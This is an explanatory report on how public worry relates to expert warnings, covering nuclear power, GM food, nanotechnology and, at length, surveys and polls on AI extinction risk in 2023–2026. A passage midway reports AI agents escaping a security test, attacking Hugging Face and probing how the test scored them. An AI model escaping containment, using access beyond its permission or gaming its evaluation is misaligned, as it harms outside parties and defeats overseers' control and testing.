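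Support also depends on where a plant would be built. Gallup's *Less Support in U.S. for Solar, Wind Energy; More for Nuclear* (2026) reports that a record 46% of Americans want more emphasis on nuclear power, but 53% would oppose a plant in their own area. The share who would accept one is 45%, compared with 58% in 1971, although the questions may have differed. Slovic's claim about trust would predict this slow and partial recovery.

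### GM food in the United States and Europe

Scientists in both the United States and Europe have generally seen less risk in GM food than the public has, but US and EU policies on it were very different. American farmers planted GM crops widely from the mid-1990s, while the European Union authorised no new ones between late 1998 and 2004.

Trust in food regulators offers one explanation. British ministers spent years assuring people that beef was safe despite BSE, or "mad cow disease", in cattle. In March 1996 they admitted that the disease had probably spread to humans. The first shipments of American GM soya reached Europe later that year, so Europeans were being told that a new food was safe soon after an earlier assurance had failed. The timing fits Slovic's account, but it cannot separate the effect of BSE from that of environmental campaigns, farming interests or trade disputes.

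Americans may also have been readier to accept scientists' judgement. Research described in a Big Think post found that a habit of deferring to scientific authority strongly influenced how Americans saw plant biotechnology. Even so, 57% of Americans in Pew's 2014 survey called GM food unsafe to eat, and half said they always or sometimes checked whether food was genetically modified when they shopped. The US government did not act on these doubts, so its policy differed from Europe's more than public attitudes would suggest.

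Many Americans also did not realise how confident scientists were. Two-thirds (67%) said scientists did not clearly understand the health effects of GM crops. Someone who believes this can respect scientists and still avoid the food. College graduates were somewhat more likely to consider GM food safe, but only 49% did.

Americans seem to have objected more to eating genetically engineered products than to the technology itself. In the same surveys, 68% of the public and 78% of scientists favoured greater use of genetically engineered plants to make fuel. That gap was 10 points, compared with 51 on whether GM food was safe to eat, though the two questions measure different things.

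### When scientists worried more about nanotechnology

Nanotechnology uses extremely small particles and structures in products such as coatings and food containers. *Scientists worry about some risks more than the public* (Scheufele, Corley and colleagues, 2007) compared a telephone survey of 1,015 American adults with a postal survey of 363 leading nanotechnology scientists and engineers. Both groups answered identically worded questions.

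The scientists were more worried about pollution and new health problems. Patheos' *Nanotech* (2007), a blog post about the study, reports that more than 30% of scientists and 20% of the public were concerned about health. The public worried more about the other five risks: loss of privacy, loss of jobs, terrorism, an arms race and self-replicating robots. Scheufele explained that the scientists were saying nobody had yet done the research, not that they had found problems.

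An expert warning does not automatically alarm the public. In November 2006 the Natural Resources Defense Council, which had petitioned against CFC sprays, urged the EPA to regulate products containing tiny silver particles. The retailers Amazon.com and Sharper Image then removed the word "nanotechnology" from their descriptions of such products. The public barely noticed, and Scheufele and colleagues point out that these efforts, unlike the warning about spray cans, received little media attention.

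Most people never heard the scientists' concerns about nanotechnology, so the public did not reject them. We can therefore learn little from this case about whether people accept a warning once they hear it. It does show that experts can be more worried than the public about a new and unfamiliar technology, which we would not expect from Slovic's list of qualities.

### Do people accept warnings more readily than reassurance?

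Experiments provide the fairest test because researchers can ensure people hear both kinds of message. The meta-analysis in the previous section found very similar effects for messages about climate change, where scientists warn, and GM food, where they reassure. This suggests that people do not generally resist reassurance more than warnings, at least when they have just read that most scientists agree.

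Nuclear power and GM food may also make expert reassurance look less effective than it is. Researchers usually run polls about technologies that have become controversial, so they are less likely to study cases where experts said that something was safe and people believed them.

How much people must give up to be cautious may matter more than whether experts are warning or reassuring them. GM food, like CFC sprays, was easy to avoid, and most shoppers saw no obvious benefit from eating it, so even a small doubt put them off. Acting cautiously on climate change may mean higher taxes and fuel prices, which gives people a reason to doubt the experts' warning.

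This would also explain why support for nuclear power can rise without much change in beliefs about safety. People give up little by rejecting it when other energy is cheap and plentiful, but more when they want to cut emissions or fear high prices. None of these studies directly varied how much people give up by being cautious, so the explanation remains untested. Researchers could test it by giving people the same expert judgement about a product while varying the price of the alternative.

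## Is there an expert consensus on the risks of advanced AI?

Most AI researchers want more research on making AI safe, and large majorities worry about misinformation and manipulation. They disagree about how likely AI is to cause a global catastrophe and about whether development should slow down. They agree on much less than climate scientists do, at least 90% of whom accept that humans are warming the planet. It is also less clear who counts as an expert, because the gravest warnings are about systems nobody has built yet.

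### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016 the research project AI Impacts has surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and in leading journals. It ran its latest survey in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. It asked researchers how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. The mean is higher because some people gave very high figures. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

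*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that in the previous survey, in October 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. The median then doubled to 10%, but the mean rose by only two points. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a few more people choose 10%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) found that in 2023 between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, already saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction.

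AI Impacts emailed 19,874 people for the latest survey, and only about 10% replied. Worried researchers may have been keener to answer. Self-selection can have a large effect. Before a Harvard event about AI and extinction, the audience's average estimate of the risk was 50.5%, though the question was slightly different. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports that most groups of researchers replied to the 2023 survey at similar rates. That is reassuring, but nobody can compare the opinions of people who replied with those of people who did not. The latest sample probably also has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less of their work.

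Most of these researchers worry more about other risks than about extinction. When they considered the next 30 years, 83% thought AI's ability to spread false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 77% said the same of large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Only 46% said so of powerful AI systems with badly set goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, just 3% named existential risk as their main concern in their own words. A researcher may think extinction has a 10% chance and still spend more time worrying about deepfakes.

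Experts' answers also depend on how the question is worded. The researchers' combined forecast was an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042. When the question was about automating every occupation instead, the date was 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap suggests that many respondents do not have settled forecasts.

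### What specialists in AI risk think

Someone who publishes on machine learning may know little about how AI could affect elections or banks. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, therefore recruited 272 people from 37 countries with experience of studying or managing AI's harms. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questions several times and see one another's reasoning in between:

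1. In September 2025 the participants rated 24 risks and could explain their ratings.
2. In October they saw how everyone had answered, along with the reasons and without any names, and could change their ratings.
3. In November they did the same again with the October results.

In a Delphi study, anonymity makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague, and the experts' written reasons can clear up misunderstandings. For example, one expert might rate "power centralization" as a minor risk because she is thinking of market share, while another rates it as catastrophic because he is thinking of dictatorship. After reading each other's reasons, they may agree, or they may still disagree even when they mean the same thing by the term, so the study can end without a consensus.

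Saeri and colleagues found a consensus among experts on who should act on AI risks. They required at least 90% of responsibility ratings to fall within one point of the median on a five-point scale, and more than 60% to match it exactly. For most risks, the experts agreed by this strict test that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high or primary responsibility. The experts also gave governments and regulators high responsibility ratings.

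The experts did not agree on which risks matter most. Each chose three top concerns from the 24 risks, so if the choices had been spread evenly, 12.5% of experts would have chosen each risk. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralization (23.5%) and disinformation (22.1%).

The experts also estimated how much harm each risk would do by 2030. They put the chance of a catastrophe at 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments took no new precautions. The highest estimate was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. The estimate for those systems fell to 12% with cost-effective precautions.

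A catastrophe in this study meant more than a million deaths, financial losses above $100 billion, or comparable damage to something like democracy, so it could fall far short of extinction. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reported that the experts saw a 10% chance of catastrophe from AI, but they had judged each risk separately and were not asked for the chance that at least one would happen.

The sample may also lean towards worried people. Some participants volunteered through a public form, and experts rated the severity only of risks in their own specialisms, which they may worry about more than other people do. Even within this group, estimates of the chance of catastrophe varied widely.

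### The International AI Safety Report

The IPCC states what climate scientists agree on. The nearest equivalent for AI is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which reviews research on what advanced AI can do and the risks it creates, from biased algorithms to a catastrophic loss of human control. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the report, and the UK's AI Security Institute and Mila, a research institute in Quebec, run its secretariat.

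The IPCC and the AI report differ most in who endorses their conclusions. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, so a government that later disputes a summary is disputing text it accepted. The AI report has no such procedure. Its chair is ultimately responsible for it, but according to its disclaimer, it does not necessarily represent the views of the chair or of the governments that supported it. The lack of government approval lets scientists publish without bargaining over each sentence, but it also makes the report easier for politicians to ignore.

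The 1986 ozone assessment is a closer match to the AI report, because scientists controlled its text too. The Montreal Protocol later gave ozone assessments a formal role by requiring its members to review the treaty's controls at least every four years in light of expert findings. No treaty gives the AI report a similar role.

Ozone scientists could also use chemistry to calculate roughly how much ozone a given quantity of CFCs would destroy. AI researchers have no comparable way to calculate the chance of losing control of a future system. Saeri and colleagues note that the lack of past cases makes such estimates especially hard to check. A better assessment body could report this uncertainty more clearly but could not remove it.

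### From a one-sentence statement to calls for a slowdown

Experts have also issued joint public warnings, the best known of which is the Center for AI Safety's 2023 *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*. It is a single sentence calling for the risk of human extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. Signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, all executives at leading AI companies. The statement gives no probability of extinction and proposes no policy, so people who disagreed about both could sign it.

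The warnings of 2026 called for more than earlier ones had. In July, employees of AI companies published a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling for slower development and for independent outsiders to help evaluate AI models. Altman agreed with him. On 28 September, 22 researchers published a paper about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. According to *Uzmanlardan korkutan uyarı*, a Turkish news report by Yeni Akit, the paper urged politicians to oversee such systems.

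Other warnings came from individuals. In early September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". His colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of human extinction within ten years at more than 10% (L.A. Times, *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?*, 2026). Paul Christiano, a prominent AI safety researcher, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, 2026).

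These warnings show that some industry leaders are concerned, but not how common concern is among experts, because a list of signatures leaves out everyone who read the text and declined to sign. The nonprofit Palisade Research interviewed current and former staff of three AI companies and published 12 of the conversations. Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes estimates ranging from at least 10% to about 50%. But Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts and acknowledges that they are not representative.

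### Does building AI make someone an expert on its future?

In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, the science writer Philip Ball (2026) argues that journalists have been far too impressed by people who work in AI, and that working in the industry makes someone a less reliable guide to its future. In his view, Hubinger's 10% estimate had no basis, and Coxon revealed no inside knowledge when CNN asked him how extinction might happen, only pointing to an incident that had already been in the news. Ball is equally unimpressed by optimists such as the Google DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, who predicts that AI could eliminate all disease in about a decade.

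The linguist Emily Bender argues in an article by Ball in Prospect that the news treats both enthusiasts and "doomers" from the industry as authorities while ignoring critics. She has a point that engineers are only some of the relevant experts, since whether AI causes extinction could depend on politics, security and human behaviour as well as on software.

The incident Coxon mentioned shows how much the choice of experts can matter. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from a security test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. An investigation found that they were mainly trying to find out how the test scored them. Many people who fear a loss of control over AI see this as an early example. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell blames OpenAI, whose engineers had switched off the usual safeguards and accidentally left a route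 to the internet. Both sides largely agree on what happened, but they disagree on whether better security would be enough once the agents are more capable.

Critics also suspect a commercial motive, because warning that a product could end civilisation makes it sound very powerful. Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere but thinks their alarm may still work as a sales pitch. Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London, adds that talk of extinction distracts from harms the companies are causing now. The companies have continued to release new models while calling for a slower pace, which gives the critics some support. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, says the companies could simply stop without waiting for their rivals.

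Some people who warn about AI accept part of this criticism. Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI company pays her. Her colleague Neel Nanda said he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduced the danger. Others have left, including Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI. He resigned from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the risks, and he called Hubinger's estimate "not unreasonable".

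People who never had a stake in a large AI company have given similar warnings. David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, worries that people are handing over more and more power to AI as it takes on military and economic decisions. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Sweden put the chance of extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050 at 60% to 80%. Outsiders can have interests too, since a nonprofit that works on AI risk depends on donors who take the risk seriously.

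The surveys are better evidence against the commercial explanation. The AI Impacts respondents had little to gain from answering a questionnaire privately, and company researchers were probably underrepresented. Half of the respondents saw at least a 10% chance of extinction or a similar outcome. Commercial motives cannot easily explain that, though researchers in any field may overestimate how powerful their subject will become.

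The objection about forecasting ability is stronger. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) do. This does not seem to be because superforecasters expect slower AI progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, found that the median superforecaster expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks reliably by 2028, two years earlier than the median expert did.

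### Agreeing that a risk matters without agreeing how likely it is

The estimates below all appear in arguments about AI and catastrophe, but they are answers to different questions. The tournament in the third row was a forecasting contest whose results came out in 2023.

| Who gave the estimate | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers in the AI Impacts survey | Extinction or similarly severe, permanent loss of human power | No time limit | Median 10%, mean 18.3% |
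| Specialists in the Delphi study | Catastrophe from dangerous AI capabilities | 2025–2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament | Human extinction from AI | This century | About 3% |
| Evan Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | Next ten years | More than 10% |

Experts disagree even when asked the same question. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes individual estimates of extinction risk ranging from effectively zero to 99.9%. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* summarises a Swedish newspaper's survey of 50 Nordic researchers and experts, which is the source of the Chalmers professors' figures. Other respondents considered the risk low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a figure.

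People who disagree this much about the risk can still want the same thing done. In a world of about eight billion people, a 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths, so someone who puts the risk at 1% may support safety research as firmly as someone who puts it at 50%. In the AI Impacts survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research. The argument from expected deaths is less persuasive to people who, like Ball, think the probabilities are invented, because they see no reason to weigh a made-up number against the harm that fraud and deepfakes already cause.

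Experts also agree less about remedies with drawbacks. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% of respondents said a faster global pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose a slower one and 29% the current one. Those answers date from December 2024, long before the Hugging Face attack. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that nearly 40% of the 103 AI researchers whom the news site Cybernews surveyed in October 2026 wanted to slow the development of the most advanced systems. The Cybernews sample is small and the question differed, so the two results do not show a trend.

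A consensus message like "97% of climate scientists agree" would therefore be hard to write for AI. The statement "Most AI researchers want more safety research" would be accurate but unlikely to alarm anyone. "Half of AI researchers see at least a 10% chance of extinction or something as bad" would be alarming, but it shows that researchers are divided, and it leaves out the nine in ten who did not reply to the survey.

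## Has public worry about AI followed expert warnings?

Americans became much more worried about AI during 2023, when prominent researchers were warning about extinction and ChatGPT was new. Since then the main measures of worry have moved in different directions, and the warnings of September 2026 hardly changed them in the first few weeks. Americans also appear gloomier about AI than academic experts, so their worry cannot simply have come from the average expert.

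### Opinion before ChatGPT

In 2018, AI ranked near the bottom of Americans' worries about global risks. A survey of 2,000 adults that year asked how likely various risks were and how much harm they would do. Among the 15 risks listed in Appendix C of the survey's report, AI tied with synthetic biology for the lowest likelihood. On average, people put the chance of harmful consequences from AI at 45%, compared with 69% for natural disasters and 68% for cyberattacks. AI also had the second-lowest score for impact, just above a failure to address climate change.

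But in the same survey, 82% of Americans already agreed that AI and robots should be carefully managed. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that American support for regulating AI rose from 57% to 66% between 2020 and 2022. It also cites a January 2023 poll in which 73% of Americans said that machines that can think for themselves would hurt jobs and the economy, about the same share as in April 2015. Some opinions that look like a response to recent warnings therefore predate them.

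### What changed in 2023

Dreksler and colleagues know of no comprehensive, long-running survey of American attitudes to AI, so this section uses several shorter ones. The longest, reported in Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. YouGov (2023) asked how concerned people were that AI would "cause the end of the human race on Earth", and the table gives the share who were very or somewhat concerned. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives.

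| Date | Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | YouGov: concerned about human extinction | Quinnipiac University Poll: more harm than good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | | |
| **Late 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT** | | | |
| December 2022 | 38% | | |
| April 2023 | | 46% | |
| **May 2023: statement on extinction risk** | | | |
| August 2023 | 52% | | |
| November 2023 | | 43% | |
| Late 2024 | | 36% | |
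| April 2025 | | | 44% |
| March 2026 | | | 55% |
| June 2026 | 52% | | |
| **September 2026: new warnings** | | | |
| September 2026 | | | 53% |

Pew's measure of public worry about AI rose by 14 points in the eight months after December 2022. During those months, millions of people tried ChatGPT for the first time and experts issued warnings, so the Pew figures cannot show which of the two alarmed people.

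YouGov's question provides limited evidence of the May statement's effect, because the company asked it both before and after the statement. Concern about extinction went from 46% among 20,810 adults in April to 43% when YouGov (2023) asked 1,989 adults in November. Concern could have risen briefly in between, but the statement left no lasting increase.

Most people nonetheless agreed with the statement when pollsters read it to them. In a July 2023 poll of 1,001 voters cited in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 70% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. WIOD's *Poll* (2023) reported a month later that about three-quarters of voters thought AI could someday threaten the existence of the human race. Agreeing with a statement takes less conviction than worrying about the risk it describes, and some respondents tend to agree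 with statements regardless of their content.

Public concern about extinction fell to 36% in late 2024, according to MarketingProfs' summary of a YouGov survey of 1,110 adults. The median AI researcher's estimate of the risk rose over roughly the same period, but the public could hardly have followed it, because AI Impacts did not publish the new figure until September 2026.

YouGov found that public concern about extinction then rose again between March and mid-2025. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) shows a similar fall and rise in the share of people who thought AI did more harm than good, which was 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. As with climate change, public worry fell while scientists had not become less worried.

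### Why worry rose again before the latest warnings

Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reported an 11-point rise in Quinnipiac's figure between April 2025 and March 2026, so most of the recent growth in pessimism came before that September. People did not report that AI affected them more. In both Quinnipiac polls, 21% said it affected their daily lives a lot, and the share who said it had no effect rose from 14% to 17%.

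Young adults account for much of the recent change. The share of Americans under 30 who told Pew they were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 31% in 2021 to 39% in 2024, according to Anadolu Agency's *Young Americans increasingly wary of AI* (2026). It reached 47% in 2025 and 55% in 2026, according to Tynes (2026) in *Pew*. Among people aged 30 and over, most of the increase came in the first two years.

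Expert warnings probably don't explain why the increase was so much larger among young people, since people of all ages could hear the same experts. Fear about jobs is a better explanation. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup found a larger change in a single year, from 62% to 75%. However, this evidence shows only that the two increases happened at about the same time, and young people may also hear more about AI risk online than their parents do.

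### What happened after September 2026?

The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 69% of the 1,277 US adults in a Reuters/Ipsos poll completed on 20 September had followed the news of AI companies' September calls for a slowdown. The share who thought AI was having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%, a change within the margin of error for a sample of that size.

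Quinnipiac University Poll's figure did not rise either. In its *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 53% expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March.

These comparisons are the best available test of whether the September warnings affected public opinion, but they cover only a few weeks and measure general pessimism about AI, whereas the warnings were about losing control of it. Someone who became more afraid of extinction might still give the same answer to a question about daily life. The autumn polls included a question about extinction, but its wording differed from that in YouGov's earlier surveys.

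Many people also already believed what the warnings said, so the warnings could not have changed their minds. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a Yahoo News and YouGov survey of 1,770 adults from October 2025, in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity and 63% thought it likely that people would lose control of it.

The main national polls from autumn 2026 asked the following.

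| Poll | Dates | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico and Public First, 2,064 adults | 13–15 September | Risk that advanced AI eventually destroys humanity | 63% at least "moderate" |
| Reuters and Ipsos, 1,277 adults | Ended 20 September | Slowing down AI development | 55% a good thing, 13% a bad thing |
| AP-NORC, 2,140 adults | 24–28 September | Pace of AI development in the US | 64% too quick, 8% too slow |
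| Quinnipiac, national sample | Published 30 September | Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| ABC, Washington Post and Ipsos, national sample | 9–13 October | Risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% "high" |

The Politico results come from *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026), the AP-NORC results from *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), and the October results from *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (The Pulse of NH). Pew published another report on AI on 29 October, *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), but its interviews took place in June, before the September warnings.

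### How can both 63% and 33% be right?

The 63% in the Politico poll combines three answers: 17% called the destruction of humanity "almost certain", 20% called the risk "significant" and 26% called it "moderate". The first two add up to 37%, close to the 33% who told Ipsos in October that the risk was high, so fear of extinction did not halve between mid-September and mid-October. In Quinnipiac's poll, 38% were "very concerned". Across the three polls, roughly a third to two-fifths of Americans took the danger very seriously, and many more took it somewhat seriously.

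The same person could answer all three polls consistently and be counted as worried in only two of them. Suppose a woman thinks AI has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, the same as the median researcher. She might call that a moderate risk and say she is somewhat concerned, which would put her among Politico's 63% and Quinnipiac's 73%. But she might not call it a high risk, which would leave her out of the 33%.

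A comment on *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the question "how concerned are you?" is also ambiguous. Some people answer according to how likely they think extinction is, and others according to how terrible it would be. Someone who puts the chance at 1% may honestly say they are very concerned.

The number of options also affects how many people seem to want development to stop. In the Politico poll, which offered two options, 48% said AI was already good enough and wanted a pause, while 31% wanted development to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop building powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while another 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults between 16 and 18 September, also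 found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Some people who choose a pause in a two-way question probably want a slowdown.

### Experts see less risk than the public

If people took their views of AI from experts, they should be about as worried as experts are. *Misalignments in AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 1,110 members of the public with 119 academic AI experts. Each participant rated a random 15 of 71 short scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, such as creating many jobs or treating humans as a threat. They rated how likely, risky and useful each scenario was, and how positive it would be overall.

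On average, the experts considered the scenarios more likely than the public did, but also less risky, more useful and more positive. In judging a scenario overall, the public gave its risk half as much weight as its benefit, and the experts gave it only a third as much. The experts would therefore be more favourable even if the two groups agreed on a scenario's risks and benefits.

This is good evidence that the public did not adopt the views of the average academic, although 119 experts is a small sample and most of the scenarios had nothing to do with extinction. But people hear from the experts who appear in the news, and those experts may be the most worried. Americans may have formed a false impression of scientists' views on nuclear power in the same way. Brauner and colleagues cite Neri and Cozman's argument that experts who speak publicly about existential threats can make people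 see a danger even when no disaster has happened.

Polls on trust in the messengers give this explanation mixed support. In Quinnipiac's poll, only 24% had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies. In a Public First poll, about half of Americans said that AI leaders who warn of human extinction believe what they say, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. People can distrust a company and still believe its leader's warning that the product is dangerous, because the warning seems to go against the leader's own interest.

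Greater knowledge does not reliably calm people either. In late 2024, 49% of Americans who said they knew a great deal about AI were concerned that it would end the human race, compared with 36% of all adults. Brauner and colleagues also cite research in which people who knew more about ChatGPT saw greater risks. Yet Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that people who use AI a lot worry about it less. Knowing a lot about the debate over AI and using it often do not always go together.

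### Can an hour of argument change people's minds?

Researchers have often tested messages about the climate consensus, but there is much less evidence on warnings about AI. One study measured opinion before and after a public event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke for 13 minutes about why advanced AI could cause human extinction. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13.

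About 180 people attended, and 89 answered the survey both before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but people chose from a few broad ranges, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, so a few people moving up one range could raise it by 20 points. Most participants (61%) did not change their answer, while 33% raised it and 7% lowered it.

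People who had heard little about the subject changed most. Nine of the 15 in this group raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Similarly, in the climate experiments, people whose estimates were furthest from the message changed most. At Harvard, however, everyone began with roughly similar estimates, and the newcomers differed mainly in being less familiar with the arguments.

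The study had no control group, so it cannot show how much of the increase came from the arguments. Answering the same questions twice may itself raise worry, as it appeared to in the control group of the large American climate experiment. The Harvard audience may have felt some pressure to agree with the speaker, although their answers were anonymous. Kestin and Soares wrote the study themselves, and Soares had an interest in finding that his talk was persuasive.

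The audience was also far from typical. They had chosen to attend an evening event about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and 93% already agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The event shows that some interested people will raise their estimates after an hour of argument, but it is weak evidence of how people respond to a headline. Nobody surveyed the audience again weeks later to see whether the change lasted.

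### What do people fear AI will do?

Extinction is not the danger that most Americans have in mind. The October poll by ABC, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked about several risks from the growth of AI, and the following shares considered each one high:

- **Hacking of secure computer systems:** 73%
- **The loss of many jobs:** 65%
- **People losing the ability to make their own decisions:** 62%
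- **More economic inequality:** 54%
- **Human extinction:** 33%

A YouGov survey about technology in general found the same order, with 84% concerned about misinformation and 83% about privacy, but only 41% about a technology ending the human race. AI researchers also worry more about false information than about powerful systems with badly set goals, so the public and the experts roughly agree on which problems deserve most concern. They may have reached this view independently, since both have seen scams and fake images.

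More people also worry about humans using AI to cause harm than about AI acting on its own. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% said they were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. A CBS poll found the same pattern. These polls took place within three months of the attack on Hugging Face and within weeks of warnings about a loss of control, which suggests that many people heard those warnings but did not come to share their main concern.

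Many Americans expect AI to harm society more than it harms them personally. In the October poll, 57% said AI was bad for society and 49% said it was bad for them. Most people expect AI to reduce the number of jobs, yet 72% told YouGov in late 2024 that they were not concerned about losing their own job or having their hours cut because of AI.

AI has become more salient, but the evidence for this is indirect. In April 2023, YouGov found that at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more people than AI did. In spring 2026, AI entered the top ten in Chapman University's annual survey of American fears for the first time. Fear of AI harming the political process ranked third and fear of it hurting the economy ranked seventh, both ahead of climate change. AI had been at the bottom of Chapman's list in 2018, but the 2026 survey used a different list and asked about several kinds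 of harm from AI separately. Neither YouGov nor Chapman asked whether AI would affect how respondents would vote.

Growing worry has not stopped people from using AI. About half of American adults now use chatbots, up from roughly a third two years ago, and in the October 2025 survey, 85% of those who had used one found it at least somewhat helpful. Even a very worried person might keep using a chatbot because giving it up, unlike giving up spray cans, would not obviously make the feared catastrophe less likely.

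## Is AI risk becoming a party issue in the United States?

Democrats now worry more about AI than Republicans do, though Republicans worried more as recently as 2024. This gap is still much smaller than the one on climate change, and it opened before 14 September 2026, when President Trump called warnings about AI a hoax. Many Republican politicians disagreed with him, so Republican voters have heard conflicting messages from their own party.

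### What Trump said and who disagreed

Two days after Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for slower AI development, Trump wrote in a series of posts on Truth Social, his social network, that the warnings were part of a "sick conspiracy" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" (Basu, 2026, *I am the Hoax Buster*). He accused Democrats of stoking the panic. The Los Angeles Times column *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn’t. Guess who’s winning* reports that he also compared the panic to their "Global Warming Scam".

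Most of the warnings had come from researchers and company heads, not Democratic politicians. By blaming Democrats, Trump linked largely nonpartisan warnings to a party and to an issue on which most Republicans already agreed with him.

His allies supported him, but they did not all make the same claim:

- **David Sacks**, Trump's AI adviser, blamed an "orchestrated media campaign" and a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that he said included former Biden officials.
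- **JD Vance**, the vice president, called the industry's requests for regulation a "Trojan horse" and said Americans "shouldn't be scared of anything".
- **Mike Johnson**, the speaker of the House, said Trump was only rejecting the prediction that everyone would be dead in ten years. He suggested that the alarm had to do with the coming election.

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took AI's risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator Kevin Cramer called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America", and Senator Thom Tillis said of the danger, "It's not a hoax." Senator John Kennedy worried that AI systems could become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. Republican Senator Josh Hawley and a Democrat had already introduced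 a bill to create a federal programme for evaluating advanced AI.

A dozen lawmakers are a small share of congressional Republicans, and few Republican voters watch MS NOW. Steve Bannon, a former Trump strategist, has a much larger following among Trump's supporters. He told a conference that people needed time to make the right decision about AI, and urged Americans not to trust anything the industry's "oligarchs" said. At the same conference, Bernie Sanders, one of the most left-wing senators, called for a pause in AI development.

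Donors were divided too. Elon Musk, who spent roughly $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, agreed with Amodei that companies should pace AI development.

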